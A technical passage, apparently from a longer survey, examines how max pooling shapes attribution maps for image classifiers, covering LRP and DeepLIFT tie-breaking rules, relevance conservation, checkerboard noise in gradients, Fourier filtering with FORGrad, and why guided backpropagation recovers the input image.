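*A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (Razzaq and Zhao, 2025) splits relevance equally among tied responses in a network that predicts how long a machine's bearings will last from their vibrations. One branch takes an image of the vibration signal, drawn as a line on a blank background, and pools it with windows of up to 3 × 3. Exact ties are probably more common there than in photographs, because a filter gives identical responses all over a blank area. The rule treats tied responses fairly and conserves relevance, but in a near tie it still gives everything to the largest response. If the relevance is 5, responses of (5, 5, 0, 0) receive (2.5, 2.5, 0, 0), while responses of (5, 4.9, 0, 0) receive (5, 0, 0, 0).

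Ties at zero are much more common after ReLU, but they cause no problem for LRP. A window of zeros contributes nothing to the next layer, so LRP's basic rule assigns it no relevance to divide.

Softmax-weighted sharing removes the jump at a tie. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, use it to explain support vector machines, which classify an input by its similarity to selected training examples. They rewrite the classifier as a small network with the same decision boundary. Its first layer has one linear unit for each pair of examples from opposite classes, and the next two layers take a smooth maximum and a smooth minimum. LRP then divides the output among the linear units with softmax weights. The parameter β controls how sharply the weights favour the largest value. Applied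 to a max pooling window with R = 5, the formula gives:

| β | Credit for 5, 4.9, 0, 0 | Credit for 5, 5, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 2.50, 2.50, 0.00, 0.00 |
| 10 | 3.66, 1.34, 0.00, 0.00 | 2.50, 2.50, 0.00, 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.61, 2.36, 0.02, 0.02 | 2.48, 2.48, 0.02, 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.56, 1.55, 0.95, 0.95 | 1.56, 1.56, 0.94, 0.94 |

A large β approximates winner-take-all, while a small one spreads credit even to positions where the filter's response is zero. The right β depends on the scale of the responses, because doubling every value in the window has the same effect as doubling β. The same β may therefore concentrate credit in one layer and spread it almost evenly in another. Power sharing is unaffected by scale and gives no credit to zero responses, but it requires non-negative responses, which ReLU guarantees.

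Unlike a max-pooled image classifier, the support vector machine's equivalent network computes a smooth maximum, whose derivatives are softmax weights. Sharing credit among several units therefore mirrors the forward computation. Bley and colleagues also share credit in nearest-neighbour classifiers, which decide by the majority class among the closest training examples. Their LRP rule divides the credit equally among a band of values around a given rank, even though the equivalent network picks out only the single value at that rank, much as max pooling does. If the band covered the top two responses in the example, each would get 2.5. Bley and colleagues report more accurate explanations than those of common methods that work for any model, but they tested whole procedures on distance-based classifiers, so it remains open whether soft sharing would help in a convolutional network.

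The main objection to soft sharing is that it explains a slightly different function. This is easiest to see with power sharing. Gradient × input for Springenberg and colleagues' general pooling formula, with its power p, gives exactly the shares of the power rule:

xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ = y · xᵢᵖ / Σₖ xₖᵖ

Proportional sharing is thus the exact attribution for a layer that adds up its window, but it doesn't describe what max pooling computes. The example gives (2.75, 2.25, 0, 0) at p = 10 and (4.41, 0.59, 0, 0) at p = 100, and the rule describes max pooling only in the limit as p grows. A softer rule can instead be justified because it shows that there was a runner-up and changes gradually when the two responses swap places. Satkiewicz and colleagues trade exactness for such benefits when they soften the choice of a maximum in the backward pass alone.

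### When the reference has a different winner

DeepLIFT, another backward method, compares the network's activations on the actual input with those on a reference input chosen by the user. Ancona and colleagues describe its Rescale rule, which replaces the derivative of each nonlinearity with a ratio:

(f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

Here z is the unit's input, and the bar marks its value on the reference. The ratio makes sense for a ReLU, which has a single input, but a max pooling unit has several inputs and requires a separate rule.

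If the reference window is all zeros, this makes little difference, and the credit is again (5, 0, 0, 0). An all-black image produces such windows in a network without biases. With biases or a different reference image, some responses to the reference can also be positive, and the largest may be in a different position from the largest response to the input.

The DeepLIFT code in two widely used libraries, SHAP and Captum, handles this case by comparing the two pooled values. If the pooled value is higher on the actual input, the code assigns the whole difference to the position with the largest response on that input. If it is lower, the code assigns the whole difference, now negative, to the position with the largest response on the reference. The response at the chosen position always differs between the two inputs, because the larger pooled value exceeds every response in the other window,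 including the one at the same position. The ratio above therefore doesn't divide by zero, and the scores add up to the change in the pooled value.

This is still winner-take-all, and the choice can be quite arbitrary. Let the reference window be (0, 3, 0, 0), so that the pooled value rises from 3 to 5:

| Method | Credit for the first response | Credit for the second response |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT code | 2 | 0 |
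| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 1.84 |
| Shapley values | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Resetting one value at a time | 0.1 | 0 |

Between the reference and the input, the second response rises from 3 to 4.9 and the first from 0 to 5. The first becomes larger only after about 97% of the path. Integrated gradients credits the second response with the rise up to that point, while DeepLIFT uses only the values at the end of the path and credits the first with everything. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximates integrated gradients well, especially in simple models. In this window, the two methods divide the credit in nearly opposite ways, although their totals agree.

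The methods differ less when the pooled value falls below its reference value. With the reference (0, 6, 0, 0), the pooled value drops by 1. The DeepLIFT code assigns −1 to the second response, integrated gradients assigns it −1.08, and its Shapley value is −1.05.

The SHAP library's deep-network explainer averages DeepLIFT scores over a set of reference inputs. Different references may have different winners, so averaging can spread credit over several positions, but the credit goes to the same position for every reference whose pooled value is lower than the actual input's. The result is not the Shapley value of the window, despite the library's name. KernelSHAP, the library's general-purpose method, estimates Shapley values by running the network forwards on many altered inputs, so it needs no rule for pooling layers.

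### What two general theories say about max units

Two papers from 2026 offer a common theory for the many backward attribution methods. Both give all of a max unit's credit to its largest input, though for different reasons.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a game between two players, who trace a path from the output to the input. At a ReLU unit, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. A unit's attribution depends on how often the paths visit it, how much weight they carry, and whose turn it is. At a max pooling unit, the player always chooses the largest response, because the payoff for reaching a response is the response itself. The move has no payoff of its own and leaves the path's weight unchanged. In the example, every path that reaches the window continues to the 5.

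One version of the paper's game reproduces the gradient, and the other reproduces a family of LRP rules that weight positive and negative contributions separately. If two responses tie, either is a best move, and the paper uses the one with the lower index. It notes that another choice would leave the forward value unchanged but alter the attribution.

In the version for LRP, players choose at random among the inputs of a linear layer, with softmax probabilities. The paper makes an exception for pooling units because a random choice there would make the game describe a different network. The payoffs in this version are logarithms, so for inputs of 5 and 4.9 at the standard setting, the probabilities would be proportional to exp(log 5) = 5 and exp(log 4.9) = 4.9, and credit would be shared in proportion to the inputs. But the value of the game at that unit would then be log(5 + 4.9), which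 is the value for a layer that adds its inputs instead of taking their maximum.

The Shapley values in the first table also come from a game, but in that game the responses are members of a team, and each value measures what one response adds to the result. *Playing the Network Backward* presents the two games as complementary and says that a network's architecture does not by itself determine which one to use. Its derivation shows that winner-take-all fits the forward computation, but not that it is the right way to assign credit.

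The paper's experiments give some indirect evidence about concentrating credit. A temperature setting controls how heavily the players favour the strongest inputs of a linear layer. On ViT-B/16, an image classifier without max pooling, a version with a low temperature and some other adjustments placed 71% of the attribution on the object, compared with 51% for the standard version. The sharper maps changed about four times as much under small changes to the input and did somewhat worse in a test that removed the highest-scored pixels. If pooling windows behave similarly, winner-take-all could make maps look more precise without making them more faithful.

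Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, treat relevance as a flow through the network, like water through pipes: whatever enters a hidden unit must leave it. Many flows satisfy this condition. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that an LRP rule selects the one flow that divides at every unit in the same proportions as a chosen reference, which comes from the forward pass. (This reference is a set of weights on the connections, not a reference input as in DeepLIFT.) If ρᵢ is the reference for connection i into a unit with relevance R, the connection receives

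R · ρᵢ / Σₖ ρₖ

For a max unit, they set the reference to the winner's value on the winning connection and to zero on the rest. Every rule in their paper therefore gives the winner a share of 1 and the other responses 0. The theorem does not determine which reference is right. With the full set of responses, (5, 4.9, 0, 0), as the reference, the same formula would give proportional sharing. Winner-take-all is an assumption in this theory, whereas in the game it follows from the players' aims.

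The theory is more informative about the jump in credit when a different input becomes the maximum. This jump occurs under every rule and leaves the total credit unchanged. Gibaru and Nyiri show that the input scores stay the same only if the pooling unit had no relevance or if the old and new winning responses would pass its relevance to the inputs in the same way. At an exact tie between two inputs of value a, the theory allows any division between (a, 0) and (0, a), including Razzaq and Zhao's equal split.

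By contrast, when a ReLU switches on, the map from the basic LRP rule can jump, but the map from a rule that follows only positive contributions stays continuous. In a test on VGG-16, noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the map from the basic rule by 1.5% and the maps from the other rules by 0.06% to 0.11%. All the rules treated max pooling the same way, so the gap probably comes mostly from the ReLUs. However, a change in which input wins a pooling window may also alter the basic rule's map more, because that rule sends large positive and negative amounts through the network.

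### Winner-take-all conserves the total

One might suspect that a backward pass loses relevance at a max pooling layer, since the forward pass discards so many values there. It does not. Let R(p) be the relevance that arrives at pooled value p, and let s(p) be the position of the winner in its window. Position q in the layer below receives the relevance of every window that it won:

R′(q) = Σ R(p), over all p with s(p) = q

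Now add up R′(q) over all positions. Every window has exactly one winner, so each R(p) appears in exactly one of these sums, and therefore

Σ_q R′(q) = Σ_p R(p)

The proof holds for relevance of either sign and for overlapping windows, where one response may be the maximum in several windows and receive relevance from each. In the matrix notation of the previous section, R′ = SᵀR, and the total relevance is unchanged because each row of S adds up to 1.

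In the nine-number example, LRP divides the deeper filter's response of 5 among the pooled values 4, 0 and 3 as 8, 0 and −3. Winner-take-all then assigns the 8 to position 2 of the feature map and the −3 to position 6, which keeps the total at 5. The pooled 3 came from a window with responses 1 and 3, so proportional sharing would divide the −3 into −0.75 and −2.25, also without changing the total.

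Any rule conserves the total if its shares add up to 1 in each window. All the LRP rules listed above meet this condition, and so would a rule that gave all the credit to the smallest response. Conservation is therefore no reason to prefer winner-take-all, and a map that conserves relevance perfectly may still put it in the wrong place.

Other parts of a network do lose relevance. Biases contribute to the output but belong to no pixel, so they absorb some of the relevance. Some rules also create relevance. One common LRP rule multiplies the share of positive contributions by 2 and that of negative contributions by −1, which conserves the total only if a unit has both kinds. In a small example from Gibaru and Nyiri, a unit with relevance 12 and only positive contributions passes on 24, and the inputs receive a total of 18 although the output is 6. Their corrected rule uses weights that add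 up to 1 at such units.

Conservation can be useful for training. Yu and colleagues train a network's heatmaps directly, along with its class scores. Apart from biases, each class's heatmap sums to its score. Lowering the heatmap everywhere for an absent class therefore also lowers its score, so the two training goals support each other.

As evidence that a map is right, though, conservation is worth little. Gibaru and Nyiri compared several rules on VGG-16, using winner-take-all at every pooling layer. To measure faithfulness, they blurred patches of 16 × 16 pixels in 200 photographs, once from the most relevant patch to the least and once in the opposite order, and took the area between the two output curves. A higher number is better:

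| Rule in the other layers | Largest error in the total | Share absorbed by biases | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP (here gradient × input) | 0.0000009 | 92% | 0.053 |
| Positive contributions only | 0.0000002 | 16% | 0.431 |
| Positive × 2, negative × −1, corrected | 0.0000006 | 32% | 0.431 |
| Flow matched to the whole forward pass | 0.0000003 | 9% | 0.329 |

With the biases counted, every rule conserved the output to within one part in a million, but faithfulness varied by a factor of eight. The basic rule did little better than a random map, which scored −0.001. All the comparisons used winner-take-all for pooling, so the differences must come from the convolutional and fully connected layers. Winner-take-all evidently doesn't prevent a map from being fairly faithful at this resolution, but the comparison cannot show whether another pooling rule would have done better.

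The size of the patches also limits what the test can detect. In VGG-16, neighbouring responses correspond to places in the image that are one pixel apart just before the first pooling layer and 16 pixels apart just before the last. Giving credit to the winner instead of an equally good neighbour can therefore shift the credit by as little as one pixel or as much as the width of a patch. Most shifts from the early pooling layers would stay within one patch, so the test would not detect them.

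## Noise that max pooling adds to gradients

A saliency map scores each pixel, so even credit that lands one pixel off is visible. Saliency maps of image classifiers often look speckled, with high scores beside scores near zero, even where the image is smooth. Max pooling causes some of this speckle when it passes gradients backwards. It is less certain how much, because strided convolutions leave a similar pattern and other properties of a network can also make gradients noisy.

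### From one winner per window to a checkerboard

If four neighbouring pooled values all have a gradient of 1 and each window has two cells, average pooling passes ½ to each of the eight cells below. Max pooling passes 1 to the larger cell in each window and 0 to the other. If the larger cells are in first, second, second and first place, the gradient below is (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0), which is uneven even though the gradient above was uniform.

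A Fourier transform measures such jumps by writing the row as a constant plus a set of waves. The spatial frequency of a wave is its number of cycles per cell. The fastest wave that a row of cells can hold goes up at one cell and down at the next, which makes half a cycle per cell. The power at a frequency is the squared amplitude of its wave. For the eight cells, the power divides up as follows:

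| Backward step | Gradient below | 0 | ⅛ | ¼ | ⅜ | ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½ | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stride that keeps the first cell | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Max pooling | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 50% | 7% | 0 | 43% | 0 |

The stride puts its zeros at regular positions, so all the added power is at the highest frequency. In general, the backward pass through a stride inserts zeros between the values, which adds periodic copies of the coarse signal's spectrum at higher frequencies (Shu, 2026, *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*). Max pooling also inserts zeros, but at irregular positions, which spreads the added power over several frequencies.

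Most of it still ends up at the fast end. Let gₖ be the gradient of the k-th pooled value and G the power spectrum of these gradients. If both cells of a window are equally likely to win, independently of the other windows, the expected power at frequency f in the row below is

P(f) = cos²(πf) · G(2f) + sin²(πf) · Σₖ gₖ²

The first term is exactly what average pooling would give. Its factor cos²(πf) falls to zero at f = ½, so average pooling suppresses the fastest alternation. Max pooling adds the second term, which grows from zero at f = 0 to its maximum at f = ½. However, real winners follow edges and textures rather than being random, so some of the fine detail in the gradient is also detail in the image.

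The effect is larger in two dimensions. When max pooling passes a gradient g to one cell of a 2 × 2 window, the squares of the four gradients add up to g². Average pooling gives each cell g/4, and the squares add up to g²/4. The other three quarters of max pooling's total come from differences between the gradients of cells in the same window.

In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) found that upsampling layers in image-generating networks often produce checkerboard patterns. The backward pass of a convolution uses the same operation, so gradients can have these patterns too. The researchers also saw a less organized high-frequency pattern, which they believed came from max pooling. Because of such patterns, some units receive many times the gradient of their neighbours for no good reason. *Feature Visualization* (2017) also reports that each strided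 convolution or pooling step creates checkerboards in the size of the gradients.

Average pooling does not always give smooth gradients either. With windows of three and a stride of two, every second cell belongs to two windows and the others to one, so an even gradient of 1 at the layer's output becomes ⅔, ⅓, ⅔, ⅓ at its input. In two dimensions, the largest value is four times the smallest. Odena and colleagues describe the same unevenness for upsampling layers of this size.

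### The frequency measurements of Muzellec and colleagues

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much of this pattern real networks produce. They took the two-dimensional Fourier transform of each map and averaged the amplitudes over 1,000 images, then over all directions, which leaves one number per frequency. They fitted a straight line to these numbers and called its slope the power/frequency slope. A steeply negative slope means the map is smooth, while a slope near zero means high frequencies are almost as strong as low ones.

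Attribution maps based on gradients had more high-frequency power than maps from perturbation methods. To find the source, Muzellec and colleagues followed the gradient backwards through ResNet50V2, a version of the ResNet classifier, and computed the slope of its power spectrum at every layer. The slope jumped wherever the network shrinks its feature maps and stayed fairly stable in between. An untrained network with random weights gave a similar curve, so training cannot be the main cause. Replacing max pooling with average pooling clearly lowered the slopes.

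The jumps alone are weak evidence because the size of the map changes at the same steps, and Muzellec and colleagues warn that slopes for maps of different sizes are not comparable. Comparing two networks at the same layer avoids this problem, but in ResNet50V2 the substitution also replaced the strided convolutions, so the lower slopes could come from that change, from removing the max pooling, or from both.

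VGG16 gives a cleaner test, because max pooling is the only operation that shrinks its maps. The results were similar:

- The slope again jumped at every max pooling layer, and the convolutions below each one partly smoothed the gradient.
- The untrained network had slightly higher slopes than the trained one.
- After max pooling, the gradient had more power at high frequencies than after the convolutions. After average pooling, it had less.

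Muzellec and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the altered networks. If they only swapped the layers, filters trained with max pooling received smaller, blurrier inputs. That would also change which ReLUs were active and so where the gradient was zero. This probably does not explain the whole difference, because the untrained network's curve shows that the pattern hardly depends on the weights. Still, comparing networks trained separately with each kind of pooling would be more convincing.

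They also varied the stride of the max pooling layers in VGG16. A stride of 1 added less high-frequency power than a stride of 2, while increasing it from 2 to 4 made no clear difference. With a stride of 1, each window still passes its gradient to a single cell, but neighbouring windows overlap and there are almost as many windows as cells, so the gradient has fewer large gaps. The noise arises when each window passes its gradient to a single cell and the windows are far enough apart that many cells receive none. Shrinking the map does not create the noise by itself, since average pooling with a stride of 2 shrinks the map just as much as max pooling does and yet smooths the gradient.

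### Filtering out the high frequencies

If high frequencies in the gradient are mostly noise, removing them should improve attribution maps. Muzellec and colleagues remove them with a method called FORGrad, which applies a Fourier transform to the gradient, deletes all frequencies above a cut-off, transforms the result back and computes the attribution map as usual. They chose a cut-off for each combination of network and attribution method by trying many values on 1,280 images and keeping the one with the highest faithfulness. They then tested FORGrad on 1,280 other images.

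For gradient × input on ResNet50, the best cut-off was 10 cycles per image, so the finest pattern that remains in a 224-pixel image repeats about every 22 pixels. The network's downsampling steps leave patterns that repeat every 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, and the filter removes all but the 32-pixel pattern. It also removes any genuine detail at the same scales as the patterns it removes. FORGrad blurs the map without determining which position in a pooling window should receive the credit.

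The table gives the results on ResNet50 for six of the seven gradient-based methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added. SquareGrad averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

| Method | Faithfulness, unfiltered | Faithfulness, filtered | μFidelity, unfiltered | μFidelity, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
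| Saliency map | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The filter considerably improved the first four methods' scores on insertion minus deletion but had no effect on the last two, which already scored well. RISE, the best perturbation method, scored 0.41. It runs the network on many randomly masked copies of the image and took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with less than one second for a filtered saliency map.

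The second measure, μFidelity, removes random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in the output with the scores of the removed pixels. It hardly changed. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the measure, which they tested with random maps unrelated to the image. Random maps made of one smooth blob had a μFidelity of 0.14, while maps with the same pixels scattered everywhere reached 0.31, not far below the 0.39 of a real saliency map. The measure evidently gives higher scores to fine-grained maps than to smooth ones.

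On faithfulness, by contrast, the two kinds of random map scored −0.018 and 0.041, and Muzellec and colleagues conclude that it has no such bias. This seems right for random maps but is less clear for maps that roughly locate the object. Deleting pixels in the order of a smooth map removes a whole region at once, whereas following a speckled map leaves neighbouring pixels from which the network may still recognize the object. Some of the gain could come from this difference. Muzellec and colleagues also tuned the cut-off on faithfulness, so the unchanged μFidelity is a reason for caution, even if μFidelity is an imperfect measure.

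Averaged over the seven methods, the filter raised faithfulness by about 0.06 on ResNet50 but only about 0.02 on ViT, a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches. Muzellec and colleagues suggest this is because ViT has no pooling or striding. But max pooling evidently is not necessary for the filter to help. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that shrinks its maps with strided convolutions alone, the average gain was about 0.05, although faithfulness fell from 0.11 to 0.07 for integrated gradients.

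### A second test of the filter

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, an independent comparison from October 2026, found much smaller gains. FORGrad raised the score for saliency maps from 0.294 to 0.308 and for integrated gradients from 0.374 to 0.407. The score for Grad-SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the input and a set of baselines, rose from 0.343 to 0.354.

These figures are hard to interpret because the paper labels them as results for ResNet50, but the unfiltered scores match its averages over four networks. Its unfiltered scores for ResNet50 alone are 0.396 for saliency maps, 0.397 for integrated gradients and 0.389 for Grad-SHAP. If the filtered scores are for ResNet50, filtering made two of the three methods worse. If they are also averages, the gains are real but small.

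The paper repeats the explanation that pooling makes gradients unfaithful, without testing it. Its separate results for the four networks nevertheless offer an indirect check. If max pooling is to blame, gradient methods should fall furthest behind perturbation methods in the networks that use it most:

| Network | Max pooling layers | RISE | Saliency map | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
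| VGG16 | 5 | 0.532 | 0.296 | 0.313 |
| ResNet50 | 1 | 0.568 | 0.396 | 0.397 |
| ConvNeXt | 0 | 0.253 | 0.158 | 0.332 |
| ViT | 0 | 0.336 | 0.325 | 0.456 |

The gap between RISE and saliency maps is 0.24 for VGG16, 0.17 for ResNet50, 0.10 for ConvNeXt and 0.01 for ViT, which is the order the pooling explanation predicts. Integrated gradients beat RISE on ConvNeXt and ViT, the two networks without max pooling. But the networks differ in many other ways, and part of the pattern comes from RISE doing badly on ConvNeXt and ViT, perhaps because its smooth masks are less suited to networks that process patches. ConvNeXt also has the lowest score for saliency maps, even though it has no max pooling.

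### Checkerboards without max pooling

A convolution with a stride of 2 can produce a checkerboard pattern in the gradient even without max pooling. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A 2 × 2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves over a 16 × 16 image in steps of two, so the windows do not overlap, and the output is the sum of all responses. The bottom-right pixel of every window is multiplied by −1 and the other three by 1, so the gradient is −1 at every second pixel of every second row and 1 everywhere else. With a stride of 1, each pixel away from the border would be multiplied by each of the four weights in turn, and its gradient would be their sum, 2.

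Herdt and colleagues studied saliency maps for hidden layers of ResNets. These layers lie above the networks' only max pooling layer, so the checkerboards there came from strided convolutions. They tried three remedies:

1. The first changes only the backward pass. It shifts the gradient of each strided convolution by zero or one pixel in each direction and averages the four results. In the row from the first table, this turns (1, 0, 1, 0) into (½, ½, ½, ½).
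2. The second applies the same averaging in the forward pass, which changes the network itself. The accuracy of ResNet34 on ImageNet fell from 73.3% to 53.3%.
3. The third replaces each strided convolution with two ordinary convolutions and a smooth downsampling step between them. Herdt and colleagues trained these new layers to imitate the old ones, and ResNet34 kept an accuracy of 73.1%.

The third remedy made the maps smoother, but the faithfulness results were mixed. With DeepLIFT, the insertion score improved by 2.1% and the deletion score got 11.8% worse, averaged over the ImageNet networks and their hidden layers. Herdt and colleagues suspect that the original network relies on fewer pixels because its strides give some pixels more weight than others, in which case part of the checkerboard would accurately reflect how the network weights its input.

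In other settings, max pooling seems to cause more artifacts than strided convolution. *Bidirectional predictive coding* (2025) describes a small network that classifies images and also reconstructs them. Its reconstructions had checkerboard patterns with max pooling, which disappeared when stride-2 convolutions replaced the pooling, although classification accuracy dropped. This result is about reconstructed images, not attribution maps, and the version with strided convolutions also ran for more steps during training.

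The gradients of vision transformers also contain grid patterns. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) traces them to attention and to the first layer, which multiplies every patch by the same weights. This is equivalent to a convolution whose stride equals its width, so the gradient can repeat from patch to patch, as in the 2 × 2 example. FORGrad's modest effect on ViT therefore does not mean that ViT's gradients are free of noise. *DAVE* removes the grid by computing maps for slightly rotated or shifted versions of the image, undoing each movement and averaging the results. Patterns tied to the image line up across the maps, so averaging preserves them and largely cancels those tied to the patches.

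Besides the spatial patterns from downsampling, badly scaled signals also seem to hide much of the image structure, at least in reconstructions. Shu passes signals back through frozen networks and rescales them at each stage with learned constants. These corrections have no spatial filter, so they cannot directly fill in the zeros. With them, the similarity between the input image and its reconstruction rose from 0.048 to 0.417 for ResNet50, on a standard scale where 1 means identical.

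### Other explanations of noisy maps

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, complained that researchers were building new attribution methods on unproven explanations of the noise. They listed three:

- **Truthful maps.** The scattered pixels really are important to the network's decision.
- **Discontinuous gradients.** ReLU and max pooling make the gradient jump between almost identical inputs, so its value at one input is partly arbitrary.
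- **Saturation.** The output has levelled off around the input, so important features have small gradients and do not stand out from the rest.

Max pooling contributes to jumps in the gradient when a different activation becomes the largest in its pooling window. It also contributes to saturation by giving the other activations in the window a gradient of zero. Both problems differ from the checkerboard pattern, which appears within the gradient map of a single input.

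SmoothGrad reduces the jumps between inputs by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image. If two responses in a window are nearly tied, each is the maximum in some of the copies, so the average includes both. But a stride skips the same positions in every copy, so averaging cannot remove its grid. This may be why FORGrad improved SmoothGrad more than any other method in the table, since averaging would have removed some of the fine pattern in ResNet50's gradients but not the part fixed by the architecture.

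Kim and colleagues proposed a fourth explanation, that networks pass irrelevant features forward instead of filtering them out, and each one that gets through a ReLU has a gradient. To test this, they replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels. The patch carried no information about the class. The network's accuracy hardly changed, but its saliency maps still had non-zero values in the patch. In a second experiment, on 100 images, they switched off activations in the feature maps. Switching off activations on the object affected the decision much more than switching off those in the background, although the filters seemed to respond to both about equally often.

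They regard the first experiment as proof that saliency maps can be inaccurate. It shows that the maps highlight pixels that are useless for the task, but the network's output may still depend on those pixels, in which case a non-zero gradient is correct. Their remedy ignores small contributions at each ReLU during the backward pass. They also found that the maps became smoother when max pooling layers divided credit among their inputs in proportion to the inputs' activations, as one would expect if giving all the credit to the largest input causes part of the speckle.

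Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, offer an explanation that applies to any architecture. Taking a derivative multiplies each wave in a function by its frequency. Suppose the output rises steadily with a pixel's value, with a slope of 1, but has a tiny ripple of height 0.01 that repeats 100 times per unit. The slope of the ripple reaches 2π · 100 · 0.01 ≈ 6.3, so it dominates the gradient although it barely affects the output. Adding noise to the input has the opposite effect, because averaging flattens fast ripples first. For squared gradients and noise with standard deviation σ, the combined weight of frequency ω is proportional to

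ω² · exp(−8π²σ²ω²)

This weight is small for slow and fast waves and peaks in between, at a frequency that falls as σ grows. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that two pixels can swap places in the ranking when the user changes σ. Their frequencies describe how the output varies as a pixel gets brighter or darker, whereas Muzellec and colleagues measure how the gradient varies across the image. The two accounts are therefore compatible. A network without pooling could have noisy gradients for the first reason, and max pooling could add a checkerboard pattern to them.

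None of this settles whether the fine patterns in the gradient accurately show how the output depends on the image. Muzellec and colleagues tried to show that these patterns carry little information by using the gradient to predict how the output changes when the image changes slightly. Removing the high frequencies from the gradient barely increased the error, while replacing the gradient with zeros, noise or a shuffled version of itself increased it much more. But this result depends on how the image changes. The prediction multiplies the gradient by the change at each pixel and adds up the products, so if the change is smooth, the high frequencies cancel out whether or not they are accurate.

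Image changes that match the gradient's high-frequency patterns have a large effect on the network's response. *Feature Visualization* describes starting from a random image and repeatedly adjusting it along the gradient to activate a chosen unit. This produces an image full of high-frequency patterns that look meaningless to people but make the unit respond strongly. The gradient of a max-pooled network thus correctly describes its response to tiny changes, including its dependence on whichever pixels feed the current maximum in each pooling window. Removing the speckle from a gradient map makes it easier to see which regions matter, but the map then describes the network's sensitivity to single pixels less accurately.

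## Sharp images that do not explain the prediction

The deconvnet of Zeiler and Fergus and a later variant, guided backpropagation, produce much cleaner images than a saliency map, with recognizable edges and outlines. Much of what these images show is the input image, which the backward pass recovers from the pooling switches and the record of which ReLUs were active. They can look almost the same whichever class the user asks about, so their sharpness doesn't make them better explanations of the prediction.

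### Three ways back through a ReLU

At max pooling and convolutional layers, the deconvnet does exactly what the gradient does. Simonyan and colleagues pointed out the connection in 2013. The main difference is at the ReLUs. Let y be the number that entered a ReLU in the forward pass and R the signal that reaches it from above in the backward pass:

| Method | Signal passed down | y = 3, R = 5 | y = 3, R = −2 | y = −1, R = 4 | y = −1, R = −2 |
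|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | R if y > 0, otherwise 0 | 5 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | R if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first rule gives the true rate of change of the output. The other two drop negative signals, which come from units that lower the output, and the deconvnet also sends signals through inactive units.

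Springenberg and colleagues devised guided backpropagation because their network had no max pooling and therefore no switches. Without switches, the deconvnet does not use the input image and produces one fixed picture per filter. This worked for the first three layers, but the pictures for higher layers had no recognizable structure. Springenberg and colleagues explain that units in those layers respond to many different patterns, so a reconstruction has to depend on a particular image. In guided backpropagation, it does so through the pattern of active ReLUs.

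To compare the methods, they replaced the strides of the trained network with 2 × 2 max pooling, which gave them switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Adding pooling after training may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, but guided backpropagation also gave cleaner images than the deconvnet in a network trained with max pooling.

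### Recovering an image from random filters

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, asked what these methods show in a network that has learned nothing. Their network has one convolutional layer with ReLU and one fully connected layer that produces the class scores. All the weights are random numbers with mean zero. If wᵢ is filter i, yⱼ is patch j of the image and vᵢⱼ is the weight of that response for the chosen class, the score is

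Σᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ · ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ)

At patch j, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded to the patch, each multiplied by max(vᵢⱼ, 0). Random filters point in all directions, but those with a positive response all have a positive component along the patch vector yⱼ. Their components in other directions cancel, so the sum points along yⱼ. The class affects only the factors max(vᵢⱼ, 0), which have the same average for every class. With enough filters, guided backpropagation therefore approximately reproduces the image, whatever the class. The proof assumes that all patch vectors have the same length. If their lengths differ, the method scales them to the same length, so faint patches come out as strong as bright ones.

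The other two methods give noise. The gradient keeps the sign of vᵢⱼ, so it adds and subtracts filters about equally often. The deconvnet drops the negative vᵢⱼ but includes filters that did not respond to the patch, so it adds filters from all directions, and they cancel.

Small filters make the recovery easier. For 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters would bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected layer has to reproduce the whole image as a single patch, so it needs far more units. In their experiments, 70,000 such units reproduced a 64 × 64 image less well than a convolutional layer with 64 filters did.

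### How the switches bring the image back

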